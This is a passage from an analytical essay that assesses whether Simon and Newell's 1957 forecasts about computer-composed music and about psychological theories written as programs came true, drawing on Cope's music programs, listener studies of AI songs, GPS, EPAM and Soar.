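The larger problem is that "interesting" is a weaker standard than the "considerable aesthetic value" the printed forecast required. People often call a piece interesting because it is unusual, or to be polite about something they don't much like. Hiller and Isaacson thought that some of their incomplete counterpoint exercises had musical interest despite obvious faults. Simon told Stewart that asking a machine to equal Mozart isn't the right test of creativity, and the forecast did not require that. But "considerable"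 value belongs somewhere in the upper part of the wide range between music that deserves a second hearing and music by Mozart.

Musical fashion at the time made "interesting" easier to achieve. In the suite's third movement, random notes chosen under a few loose rules produced dissonant, rhythmically complex music, and Hiller and Isaacson noticed that some of it resembled contemporary work. They found the older, simple-sounding style harder to program because it left far less to chance. Cage and his followers were also using chance deliberately. A musician who knew their work could have taken an unlabeled recording of the suite for another modern experiment and heard nothing in it that required a skilled composer.

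Simon's speech contains the strongest evidence against his later claim. In the extracts at Conversable Economist, he tells the operations researchers that the ILLIAC composes music, using, he believes, Palestrina's counterpoint, and that he has heard from "a competent judge" that the product is "aesthetically interesting". In 1994 he reported the same two words from his musicians. By the standard he applied in 1994, the forecast had already come true on the day he made it. The only difference is that he had one judge in 1957 and several later. He could have found a few more within a week, since a recording of the first three movements had existed for over a year.

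If the slippage ratio were measured from the speech to the suite's first performance, it would be about −0.13. A negative ratio means that the event came before the forecast, so there was nothing left to predict. Simon's rewording of the theorem forecast raised the same problem. In the speech, though, he clearly expected more than the ILLIAC had done. He called its music interesting, and moments later predicted music of considerable value within the next ten years.

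The best case for Simon relies on the *Computer Cantata* rather than the suite. The cantata dates from about five and a half years after the speech, so if the musicians' approval of it is enough, the ratio is roughly 0.5 and the forecast came true early. But this case treats "interesting" as equivalent to "considerable aesthetic value" and depends on the word of a few unnamed people.

Simon never withdrew the claim. In an email four years after the interview, Simon (1998) called the set of predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". For music, though, he had cited no critic, and Hiller recalled hostility, though he had more reason than anyone to remember praise. As worded in print, the forecast had very probably failed by November 1967.

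## Computer music and its listeners since 1967

After November 1967 the music forecast could only come true late. Its printed criterion was that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value", but later writers have often substituted easier tests, such as whether listeners can tell the music from human work, whether they like it, or whether they stream it millions of times. None of these amounts to critical acceptance; many popular songs, for example, get bad reviews.

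### How David Cope's program recombined old music

The strongest candidate of the 1980s and 1990s was Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program by David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Cope began it in 1981, when he was stuck on an opera commission. According to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, he first wrote the rules himself, much as Hiller and Isaacson had done for the ILLIAC. After a year the program could write Bach-style hymn settings about as well as a college sophomore with a C average. Cope then decided to have the program derive its rules from existing music.

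Cope's *Recombinant Music* (1991) starts from a musical dice game by Mozart. The game has sixteen places to fill and eleven measures to choose from for each, which allows 11^16, or about 46 quadrillion, different pieces. They all make sense because Mozart wrote the measures to be interchangeable. Ordinary music can't be rearranged so freely. When Cope cut two passages from Mozart's sonatas into single beats and shuffled them, he got "musical gibberish".

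His program therefore had to work out which fragments could replace each other:

1. It looked for signatures, Cope's name for short patterns that recur in several works by one composer, often near the end of a phrase. It kept these whole and in their original position.
2. It labeled the other fragments by their role in the harmony. A fragment might use the home chord, for example, or the chord that usually leads back to it.
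3. It took the order of the labels from one existing piece and filled each place with a fragment that had the right label, from any piece in its database. It then moved fragments up or down so that the melody didn't jump at the joins.

To find signatures, the program had to recognize that two patterns are alike even when their notes differ. Cope's example is a pair of neighboring measures in a Mozart sonata that share fewer than half of their pitches. The program ignored the pitches and compared the moves from note to note, counted in half steps. A minus sign means a move down, and 0 means a repeated note or a rest:

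| Measure | Moves in half steps |
|---|---|
| First | 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 |
| Second | 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1 |

No move differs by more than one half step, so with a tolerance of one the program treats the measures as the same pattern. Cope had to choose the tolerance. A tolerance of zero would miss this match, and too high a tolerance would count unrelated phrases as signatures.

People contributed a great deal to the results. Human composers had written all the fragments, and Cope decided where phrases should repeat in one sonata movement. *But is it Mozart?*, a sceptical 1997 essay in The Independent, adds that he picked the most promising version from a large amount of uneven output and polished it. Hiller and Isaacson had instead deliberately sampled average results for the *Illiac Suite*.

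### Listening tests and reviews of Cope's program

In October 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three short keyboard pieces for an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one was by Cope's program, and one was by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. According to a *New York Times* article, the audience thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. Sullivan (1997), in *Music*, passed the article on to a mailing list that had been discussing Simon and Newell's forecasts.

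The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who presided over the contest, usually got a less dramatic result when he played such pieces in lectures. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he reports that about two-thirds of an audience would pick out the real Bach. But at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook one of the program's mazurkas for Chopin.

These contests show that trained musicians can mistake a program's work for a great composer's. But the *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that such tests conflate artistic success with being indistinguishable from human work.

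Hofstadter's own reaction is better evidence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had predicted that composing programs would produce no new kinds of beauty for a long time. In 1995 he played one of the program's Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano, knowing that a computer had composed it. He noticed a few glitches, but the piece "did not feel emotionally empty", and it shook him. He made this judgment publicly, but he was not a music critic, and he was praising an imitation for how well it captured Chopin.

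Critics were harder to please. In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) complains that a local reviewer panned a 1989 concert two weeks before it took place, without having heard any of the program's music. Jim Aikin of *Keyboard* magazine, who did listen, heard Mozart's turns of phrase, with suitable bass lines and cadences in the right places, but concluded that "it was bad Mozart". In a 1997 review in *Computer Music Journal*, K. Putnam granted that the imitations of historical styles succeeded but asked what this signified.

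Performance made listeners' verdicts harder to interpret. Stephen Smoliar suggested that the players deserved the credit for a successful 1989 concert. Cope used a mechanical piano for the first album, *Bach by Design*, and Jason Vantomme objected that he could hardly judge the music without human expression. Cope protested that the program could never win. Garcia (2015) reports in *Algorithmic Music* that the album's first three reviews were negative because the playing was so stiff, and that the next album, which had human players, got better reviews.

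The opera that had started the project got the warmest reception. Cope, whose music had already been staged at Carnegie Hall, eventually gave the program a database of his own works, and Pacific Standard reports that the resulting score brought him "the best reviews of his life". He told Garcia that the composing took about two days once the program was ready, and that the premiere came eight years after the commission. The commission dates from 1980, so the premiere was in about 1988.

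The essay in The Independent gives a reason to doubt that recombination could produce much better music. It suggests that a program trained on a composer's earlier works and the conventions of the period could generate up to 90 per cent of a masterpiece, but that the other 10 per cent separates Mozart from Salieri. The percentages are a guess, but the argument fits Aikin's complaint, since he had found all the conventional parts of Mozart in place. Cope later wrote another program, Emily Howell, to compose in a style of its own. It presented him with musical phrases, learned from his yes or no answers, and built a score from the exchange.

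### Songs made by neural networks

Companies such as Suno and Udio now sell a different kind of program, a neural network trained on recordings that turns a typed description into finished audio, with singing if desired. Researchers have tested this music on many more people than heard the music of Cope's programs in contests.

The most quoted result comes from a survey by the polling firm Ipsos for Deezer, a French streaming service. Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults in eight countries online in October 2025 (Deezer, 2025). According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), respondents heard three samples of rock, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, and 97 per cent could not tell the difference.

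If passing meant identifying all three samples correctly, the listeners did worse than chance, since tossing a coin for each sample would succeed one time in eight. Listeners who do worse than chance have probably noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Three samples are also too few to support a claim about AI music in general.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs that independent artists had released before Suno existed, and analyzed answers from 308 people, each of whom judged four pairs. When the pairs were random, listeners who picked one song as AI-generated were right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent if the songs had lyrics.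 Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years also did better.

Critics can probably spot AI songs more often than the Deezer figure suggests, because a critic who knows a genre well is in roughly the same position as the listeners who compared similar songs. But training does not always help. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 musically trained people and found only a very small link between who had composed a melody and who the listeners thought had.

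People often like the music too. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), Grötschla, Solak and colleagues had more than 2,500 people compare clips from 12 AI systems and from human musicians. In 7,800 of the comparisons, listeners chose the clip they preferred. Two versions of Suno and one of Udio ranked above the human recordings, and the other nine systems ranked below them. However, the clips lasted ten seconds, which is long enough to judge a sound but not the return and development of themes that Hiller and Isaacson's programs had lacked.

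Listeners with more musical knowledge have been less impressed. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies. In one, 50 musically knowledgeable people compared string quartets and piano improvisations without knowing who had composed them, and generally rated the human ones higher. Of all these listeners, they are probably the most like the critics in the forecast.

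### How ratings change when listeners know

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, tested 152 people with two pairs of one-minute pieces, one pair calm and one upbeat. Each pair had a piece by Suno and one by a human producer, both written to the same brief. These are the shares of listeners who preferred the AI piece:

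| What listeners knew | Calm pair | Upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 41% | 37% |
| No labels | 69% | 39% |
| Swapped labels | 72% | 50% |

In the calm pair, listeners preferred the AI piece by a wide margin unless they knew it was AI. Without labels, most mistook the AI piece for the human one. Of the 34 who preferred it, 32 had made that mistake, so many may have been favoring what they took to be human work. Each mood had only one pair of pieces, and the upbeat results show how much depends on the choice of piece.

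*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reports how 178 listeners rated 76 tracks, all made by AI. Listeners who thought the tracks were film soundtracks rated them 3.18 out of 5 on average, while those who knew that AI had made them gave 2.88. After the researchers adjusted for listeners' attitudes to AI and other personal differences, the gap shrank to about 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant. The choice of AI system made a bigger difference, with listeners rating Suno's tracks about 0.6 points higher than Stable Audio's.

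A label can also change what people imagine as they listen. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) found that 300 listeners imagined a story for 57 per cent of the pieces labelled as human and 50 per cent of those labelled as AI, whoever had composed them. The effect of labels varies, however. He and Sun's review includes five experiments in which the bias against AI music was clearer for classical than for electronic music, and a small study in which people rated pop songs higher for positive emotion when they thought AI had made them.

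Cope told of a concert in Santa Cruz where the program notes didn't mention that Emily Howell was a computer program. A chemistry professor described the piece as one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later he heard a recording of it at a lecture about Emily Howell. As Cope remembered it, the professor then called the music pretty but said he could tell at once that a computer had composed it.

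These results make "accepted by critics" ambiguous, because the same critic might accept a piece without knowing its origin and reject it after finding out. Simon hid the origin from his musicians to remove prejudice, but hiding it can also make an imitation seem better than it is. Someone who mistakes a program's mazurka for Chopin's hears a copied style as an invention, and a critic may reasonably value invention.

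Critics normally know whose work they are reviewing, so the forecast most naturally means that they would value the music knowing a computer wrote it. That is a harder test than a blind hearing, but the disadvantage does not seem large enough to explain a complete lack of acclaim. A gap of 0.3 on a five-point scale could change a borderline verdict, but it would hardly keep critics from recognizing music of obvious quality.

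### Uploads, streams and critics

Deezer has used software to detect AI-generated tracks since January 2025. Its press release on the Ipsos survey, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) show how quickly the supply grew:

| Date | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
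| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | Over 34% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | About 44% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% at peak |

Few people listen to AI music, which accounts for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer. In 2025 the company judged 85 per cent of those streams fraudulent, which usually means that someone used bots to play the songs and collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, real listening to AI music makes up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer.

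Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures may understate demand elsewhere. Deezer (2026) reports that nearly half of the users who join from another service have AI tracks in their playlists. In 2025 The Velvet Sundown, a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) reports that such projects are among Spotify's most-streamed artists.

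Popularity of this kind does not satisfy the forecast, and reviews by named critics are much scarcer than listening studies. Wu and Holmes quote one verdict on The Velvet Sundown, from the writer Ian Bogost, who said each of its lyrics "makes you think, until you realize that, no, it doesn't at all". They call the song they describe neither engaging nor unpleasant, well short of the considerable aesthetic value the forecast required.

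### The earliest dates and the human share

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would "write" the music, so the date of the forecast's fulfillment also depends on how much of the work people may do. Cope's own view would rule out his program. He argued in 1999 that he was the composer of its works, because it composed nothing unless a person set it going and it followed its programmer's instructions. He later compared computers to shovels, which get no credit for digging the hole.

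This standard is too strict to be what Simon and Newell meant. Someone always has to write a program and start it, so by Cope's argument no computer could write music and the forecast could never have come true. A more reasonable standard is that people may build the program and set the task, but the computer has to choose the notes.

Cope's opera only partly meets that standard. The program arranged the notes but took them from music Cope had already written. Songs by Suno meet it better, because a user may supply only a description. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri used the first piece Suno produced, unedited. But the evidence for that piece is that many ordinary listeners preferred it to one other piece, and no critic was involved.

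| Reading | Best case | Date | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: good reviews are enough, and the program may reuse a composer's own music | Cope's opera | About 1988 | About 3.1 |
| Lenient, but critics must know that a computer composed the music | Cope's second album, *Classical Music Composed by Computer* | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Strict: critics find considerable value in music whose notes the computer chose | No clear case | Not by December 2026 | At least 6.9 |

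The evidence for both lenient dates is weak. A profile of Cope reports the opera's reviews but names no critic, and the reviewers may not have known about the program. The album's reviewers could tell from its title that a program was involved, but their reviews could have been better than those of *Bach by Design* and still lukewarm.

Both dates also depend on accepting Cope's large share in the work. If recombining human music or having a person choose the best results disqualifies a work, neither the opera nor the album counts. The forecast is then still unfulfilled after 69 years, by the lenient standard as well as the strict one.

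## Psychological theories as programs: the claim and the record by 1967

Simon and Newell's fourth prediction was that most psychological theories would be programs or qualitative statements about programs. They could do more to make it come true than they could for their prediction about music, because they were writing such theories themselves. But they had begun recording how people solve problems only about a year before the speech.

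### How a program can be a theory

A program counts as a theory when a psychologist offers it as an explanation of how people carry out a mental task and tests it by comparing its steps with theirs. Newell and colleagues compared such a program to a differential equation that describes an electrical circuit. An engineer can use the equation to work out what the circuit will do, even though the equation looks nothing like a circuit. Likewise, they weren't claiming that brains are built like computers. A program lists elementary steps, such as comparing two symbols or storing one, and gives exact rules for combining them, so anyone can deduce how a person who followed it would behave. The computer only does the deducing, and they thought people could have written such theories if computers had never existed.

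Writing a psychological theory as a program was attractive because a program has to specify every step. A psychologist writing in ordinary language can say that the answer came by "insight" without explaining how, but a program with a gap like that will not run. A program that runs may still be a wrong account of how people think, so it must also solve the problems that people solve, in the same way.

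The Logic Theorist passed the first test, but there was little evidence on the second. In 1958 Newell and colleagues could point only to broad resemblances to people; for example, hints helped the program as they help a student. They had written the program to prove theorems rather than to fit observations of people, and they expected many of its details to differ from human thinking. A detailed program also describes only one person doing one kind of task, so a general theory of problem solving would have to state what many such programs have in common.

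### The General Problem Solver at work

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the attempt to do better on both counts. In a memoir of Newell for the National Academy of Sciences, Simon recalls that in the summer of 1957 he and Newell found its main idea, which they called means-ends analysis, in the transcript of one person working on logic problems. The solver compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator, an action that usually reduces differences of that kind. They had a first flowchart by October, a month before the speech.

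Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the method with a traveler in Pittsburgh who wants to reach an office in California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that reduces it is a flight. Before he can board, he has to get to the airport and buy a ticket. These become subgoals, and he tackles each by the same method.

In logic, the operators were rules for rewriting expressions, and a table listed which rules reduced which differences. The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reprints a run in which GPS had to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It went roughly like this:

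1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds that the parts are in the wrong order. The rule for swapping the two sides of an "and" gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".
2. The right-hand parts now match, but the left-hand part has "implies" where the goal has "or". GPS picks a rule that turns "or" expressions into "and" expressions. The rule doesn't fit an expression with "implies", so GPS sets itself the subgoal of changing "implies" to "or". That is the difference it was trying to remove in the first place. The subgoal is no easier than the original goal, and GPS drops it.
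3. It tries another rule, by which "not-P implies Q" is the same as "P or Q". The result is "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", which is the goal.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had separated the general procedure from the facts about the task, so the same program could work on problems outside logic once someone had described them to it. Writing that description was a large part of the work, though, because a programmer had to decide which features of the situation mattered and which actions were available. When a person solves a problem, those decisions are often the hard part.

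### One student and the program

To find out whether people work this way, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud while solving problems, and recorded what they said. Psychologists, who had given up introspection as unreliable some fifty years earlier, were suspicious of this method. Newell and colleagues replied that people who introspect give theories about their own minds, whereas thinking aloud is behavior, like circling an answer on a test. Researchers treat the words as data rather than an explanation, and still have to infer the thought processes behind them. Newell and Simon coded the transcripts by hand, which was laborious, and a later attempt to automate the job only partly succeeded.

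The best-known comparison is in Newell and Simon (1961), in *GPS*. A student had to turn "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" into "not (not-Q and P)", and GPS worked on the same problem. This is how the opening moves compare:

| The student | GPS | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks of keeping just one half of the expression, then sees that this would lose P or Q | Tries keeping each half in turn and rejects both for the same reason | Close, but the student dealt with both halves together |
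| Looks for a way to remove "implies" so that a rule for combining the halves will apply | Sets the same subgoal | Yes |
| Changes "implies" to "or" in both halves at once | Changes the left half, then the right | Same result, different steps |
| Finds that one R has a "not" and the other doesn't, and decides that he should have changed only the left half | Finds the same obstacle and changes the right half back | Same expression, reached differently |
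| Sees that the combining rule still doesn't apply, and is stuck | Runs out of things to try | Yes |

It is impressive that the student and the program tried the same rules for the same reasons and got stuck on the same expression. Newell and Simon suggested that the student might have considered the two halves one after the other, as GPS did, and mentioned only the result. They may have been right, but nothing in the recording could confirm it. They accepted that GPS lacked whatever made the student change his mind about an earlier step. This was one of the gaps that Dreyfus held against the theory.

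The comparison covers one student and one problem. Newell and Simon had also taken the program's method from transcripts of people doing this kind of task, so the program's agreement with another such transcript is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new task would have been.

More transcripts showed more differences between people and GPS. Laird and Rosenbloom describe how people working on logic problems would briefly ignore the details of an expression, sketch a plan, and then fill it in. The original GPS couldn't do this. A later version could, but it solved the whole problem in outline before turning to the details, while people moved back and forth between the two.

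### EPAM and the learning of lists

Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, applied the approach to an experiment psychologists had been running for decades, in which people memorize lists of nonsense syllables. His program was EPAM, the Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer.

People who learn a list in order make the fewest mistakes at the two ends and the most a little past the middle. Feigenbaum and Simon (1961), in *A Theory of the Serial Position Effect*, explained this by assuming that the learner takes in one item at a time, needs on average a fixed number of seconds for each, can hold very little in immediate memory, and uses certain positions as anchor points from which to learn the rest.

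A simplified version shows why this produces the curve. Suppose a list has seven syllables, and the learner starts at the two ends, works inward, and gets each syllable wrong once for every syllable he learns before it.

| Position in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 6th | 4th | 2nd |
| Errors | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
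| Share of all errors | 0% | 10% | 19% | 29% | 24% | 14% | 5% |

Errors peak in the middle and are more frequent just after it than just before it. Someone who needs twice as long for each syllable will make about twice as many errors at every position, so the shares in the bottom row stay the same. The psychologists McCrary and Hunter had reported this pattern in 1953. Their curves for easy and hard material differed considerably as raw counts but almost coincided as percentages.

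This was a success because the theory accounted for a well-established result that others had found. But Feigenbaum and Simon noted that a simple mathematical model gave the predictions as well as a computer did. The explanation was the order of learning, which could be stated without a program.

The program contributed more to explaining why people forget. EPAM stored syllables in a branching network of tests, such as whether the first letter is a J, and learned only as many tests as it needed to tell the syllables apart. *Forgetting in an Association Memory* (Feigenbaum and Simon, 1961) explains how EPAM forgets even though nothing in its memory is ever erased. As the network grows, old items become harder to reach. For example, if EPAM learns to answer DAX with JIR when it knows no other syllable beginning with J, it stores only the J as a cue. Once it learns JUK, the J no longer leads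 reliably to JIR, although JIR is still stored. Interference between similar items was already a familiar finding, and EPAM produced it through ordinary learning, without a separate process of decay.

According to a note in Stanford's catalog, Feigenbaum and Simon published their paper on list learning in the *British Journal of Psychology* in 1962 only after "much editorial conflict".

### Neisser's criticism and Simon's reply

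Ulric Neisser, a psychologist at Brandeis University, was not hostile to computers and had written about machine pattern recognition with Oliver Selfridge. In *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, an article in *Science* in 1963, he argued that existing programs lacked three connected features of human thought:

- Growth. A person's thinking develops from infancy, and each experience changes the mind that meets the next one. A programmer hands a program its abilities more or less complete.
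- Emotion. Human thinking begins in close connection with feelings and bodily needs, and never entirely loses it.
- Mixed motives. People nearly always act for several reasons at once. A chess player may want to win, to impress a friend and to get home for dinner, while a chess program has only the game.

The criticism does not depend on how well programs perform. A program could play perfect chess and still be a poor theory of chess players if it left out what makes them careless, bored or nervous. The criticism applies more to GPS than to a theory of list learning, because in list-learning experiments the experimenter has deliberately removed most of what might interest or upset anyone.

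In 1967, the year of the deadline, Simon replied with *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* in *Psychological Review*. He accepted that a theory of thinking had to deal with motives and emotions, and tried to show that a system that does one thing at a time could do so. Such a system can serve many goals by queuing them. It needs rules for when to move from one goal to the next, for instance when the result is good enough, time has run out, or repeated failure makes success unlikely. One action can also serve several goals if the system accepts only solutions that satisfy all of them.

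To account for emotion, Simon added an interruption mechanism. While working on one task, the system monitors for needs too urgent to wait in a queue, and it stops the task when one appears. The trigger might be a sudden noise, hunger, or a memory that causes anxiety. Simon proposed that much of what people call emotional behavior accompanies such interruptions. He explained growth through learning, since experience changes both what interrupts a person and how he responds. A child who has often met dogs, for example, may stop being startled by them.

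In his reply, Simon answers the claim that programs could not have these features even in principle. He is less convincing on mixed motives, since pursuing several goals in turn is not obviously the same as wanting several things at once. He also says little about what emotions feel like or why they outlast the emergency. Neisser had been describing the programs of his day, and Simon offered only a design in prose, with no running program and no transcripts to compare it with, so the gap Neisser had pointed out remained in 1967.

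### The theory in 1970

Three years after the deadline, in *Human Problem Solving*, an address for an award from the American Psychological Association, Simon and Newell described a theory that had changed a good deal. GPS and its method of reducing differences had been at the center of the theory for a decade. They now treated that method as a special case of a more general process, in which people search selectively through the possible states of their own knowledge about a problem, using whatever structure the problem has.

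Their showpiece was a puzzle that asks people to replace each letter with a different digit so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Someone who tested five a minute would need about a month, but many people finish within ten minutes, and they find the digits in much the same order. Simon and Newell explained this by a rule of thumb, which is to work on the column with the fewest unknowns:

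1. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
2. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. That is possible only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and 1 carries in. T is already 0, so E is 9.
3. The remaining letters follow in a similar way, starting with R = 7, A = 4, L = 8 and G = 1. Only N, B and O leave anything to try out, and the sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

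The rule also leaves people less to remember, because each digit is certain once found and they can write it down. So the order in which people find the digits is evidence for the theory that they work one step at a time with a small short-term memory.

Chess provided similar evidence. MATER, Baylor and Simon's checkmate program, kept a list of all the promising positions it had met and returned to whichever looked best, which is the best way for a program to search. Human players can't remember a long list of positions, so they follow one line of moves to its end, go back to the position on the board and start another line. MATER was a worse theory of how people search because it searched more efficiently than they do.

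Simon and Newell acknowledged that they had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks (chess, logic and letter puzzles), all of them highly structured. They also acknowledged that it explained what people did only after they had found a way to represent the problem, and that how people found one was mostly unknown. The address illustrates why representation matters with a tennis club whose 109 players want a knockout tournament with as few matches as possible. There are far too many possible draws to search through. But someone who notices that every match eliminates one player, and that 108 players have to be eliminated, can see without searching that any draw takes 108 matches.

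Some critics concluded that finding the representation was the only real problem solving. Simon and Newell answered that a person who has solved one chess problem or letter puzzle already has a representation for the next, and still finds it hard. This shows that search is part of problem solving, but not how large a part it is in problems other than puzzles, such as the sick-leave policies and school systems in the 1957 speech.

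### What the prediction required

The forecast was about "most theories in psychology", which include theories of perception, child development, personality, mental illness and social behavior, as well as learning and thinking. Programs for problem solving alone could therefore not have fulfilled it.

The forecast also allows theories that take the form of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", which makes the test easier to pass. A sensible reading is that a theory counts only if the psychologist presents it as being about a program, or about steps of information processing like those in a program. If it were enough that someone *could* program the theory, every clear theory would count and the forecast would have predicted nothing. The claim that people search one step at a time with a small short-term memory clearly counts, as does Simon's reply to Neisser.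 The claim that rewards make behavior more frequent does not, although anyone could write a program with that property.

On this reading, some theories already counted in 1957. Newell and colleagues themselves named two earlier theories that came close to being programs: Adriaan de Groot's account of how chess players think and Jerome Bruner's account of the strategies people use to form concepts.

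Qualitative statements about programs, which the forecast's second clause allowed, could also be serious psychological theories, as long as evidence could count against them. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon point out that some of the most important theories in science are short and qualitative, such as the theories that living things consist of cells and that germs cause most diseases. They put their own hypothesis, that general intelligence requires a system for manipulating symbols, in the same class.

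### The share of theories by November 1967

Textbooks suggest that writing psychological theories as programs was a small but recognized approach. In 1970 Simon and Newell referred readers to two standard ones, Hilgard and Bower's *Theories of Learning* (1966) and Hilgard and Atkinson's *Introduction to Psychology* (1967), for "brief descriptions" of GPS. Introductory students were therefore hearing about the program, but the textbooks would probably have covered it at more length if most theories in the field had been written as programs.

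Neisser's own textbook, *Cognitive Psychology*, came out in 1967, the deadline year, and is better evidence for the lenient reading. He treated perception and memory as the processing of information, and thought that trying to understand the mind was much like trying to discover how a computer had been programmed. Yet he declined to write his theories as programs because he thought existing programs were far simpler than human thought. His book could therefore count only under the forecast's second clause.

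Simon and Newell wrote in 1970 that information-processing psychology "has joined (or been joined by) the mainstream" of experimental psychology. They didn't claim that it accounted for most theories. An approach can be part of the mainstream with far fewer than half of a field's theories, and experimental psychology was only one part of the discipline.

Any figure for 1967 is a rough estimate. Running programs existed for logic, chess, letter puzzles, algebra word problems, number and letter series, concept learning, rote memory and a few other tasks. They probably made up 1 or 2 per cent of all theories in psychology, which also studied neurosis, prejudice and color vision. Including theories of information processing stated in words, mostly about memory, attention and perception, might raise the share to between 5 and 10 per cent. Even if the upper figure is too low by a factor of four,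 the prediction had failed by November 1967.

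## How much of psychology came to state its theories as programs

By 1973, more than five years after the deadline, Newell was publicly worried about the state of psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), his commentary on the papers from a Carnegie Mellon symposium on visual information processing, he praised the papers but doubted that work of this kind would ever add up to a science of the mind.

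### Newell's complaint

In a few minutes, Newell listed 59 effects that experimenters had discovered, from the limits of short-term memory to the illusion that makes the moon look larger near the horizon. Psychologists mostly explained such effects by asking either-or questions, and he listed 24 of these, such as whether people learn gradually or all at once. The answers never seemed to settle anything. For example, when people hear different items in each ear at the same time, they find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. The first explanation of this was 18 years old, hundreds of papers had followed, and *Science* had just published another explanation.

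Newell thought the trouble with most theories was that they didn't specify which of several possible methods people used to do a task. In one of the symposium papers, David Klahr measured how long people take to say how many dots they see when there are only a few. Each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When Klahr kept only the trials in which one person answered without moving his eyes, the figure dropped to 25 milliseconds. The first figure was an average across two methods, so it didn't describe either of them.

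To prevent this, a theory would have to specify the whole method, including the rules that decide which step comes next. Several speakers had drawn flow diagrams, but Newell objected that these were "not sufficient to perform their tasks". He suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that do the experimental task, work together on one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that reads the instructions for many small experiments and carries them all out.

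This is strong evidence against the forecast, and it comes from Newell, who made the forecast with Simon. The symposium was at his own university, in the branch of psychology where theories were most likely to be written as programs, and he thought the work of Bill Chase and Simon came closest to a complete model. He knew of other quantitative theories but wrote that they did not "dominate the current style of research". If few theories in that branch were programs, most theories of personality or mental illness can't have been programs either.

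The complaint is weaker evidence against the forecast's second clause, about qualitative statements. Newell was pleased that almost all the papers treated people as information processors, and many theories of that kind fit the clause. But the symposium was about information processing, so its papers are poor evidence about the rest of psychology.

### Soar, a fixed set of mechanisms

Newell spent much of his later career on the third remedy, a single program for many tasks. He started from production systems, which are programs made of separate if-then rules. In the letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, one rule might be "if you know both digits in a column, add them". The rules have no fixed order, and each applies whenever its condition matches what is in working memory, the program's short-term store. Laird and Rosenbloom report that the idea came from transcripts of people thinking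 aloud. Newell and Simon wrote down the conditions under which a person took each step, and together these pairs of conditions and steps formed a program.

A set of rules for one puzzle is a theory of only one task, so Newell wanted a cognitive architecture, which he defined as "a fixed set of mechanisms" for using what is in memory to pursue goals. He compared it to a computer's hardware, with knowledge as the software. A psychologist who models a new task may add knowledge but may not change the mechanisms, and so cannot invent a new kind of memory for each experiment.

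Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began work on their architecture, Soar, in the early 1980s. It works roughly like this:

1. Rules that match the present situation propose actions and state preferences among them.
2. If the preferences single out one action, Soar takes it.
3. If they don't, Soar has reached an impasse. It makes resolving the impasse a new goal, and searches for a way to do so.
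4. When the search succeeds, Soar stores the result as a new rule. The next time it meets the same situation, it can act without searching.

The last step, called chunking, makes Soar faster with practice. According to Busemeyer's *Introduction to Cognitive Modeling* (2006), Newell reviewed many studies of skill learning and found that people's response times fall as a power of the number of practice trials. If someone's time halves between the first trial and the tenth, it will halve again only by the hundredth. Chunking can produce this kind of curve because the most common patterns become rules first.

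Simon did not join the project. He kept writing separate programs for particular kinds of thinking, which, in his words, "do not pretend to model the whole mind".

### ACT-R and a fit to human data

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon, also runs on if-then rules but adds equations for how long it takes to remember something. A textbook from Lumen Learning compares ACT-R to a programming language in which psychologists can write more specific models.

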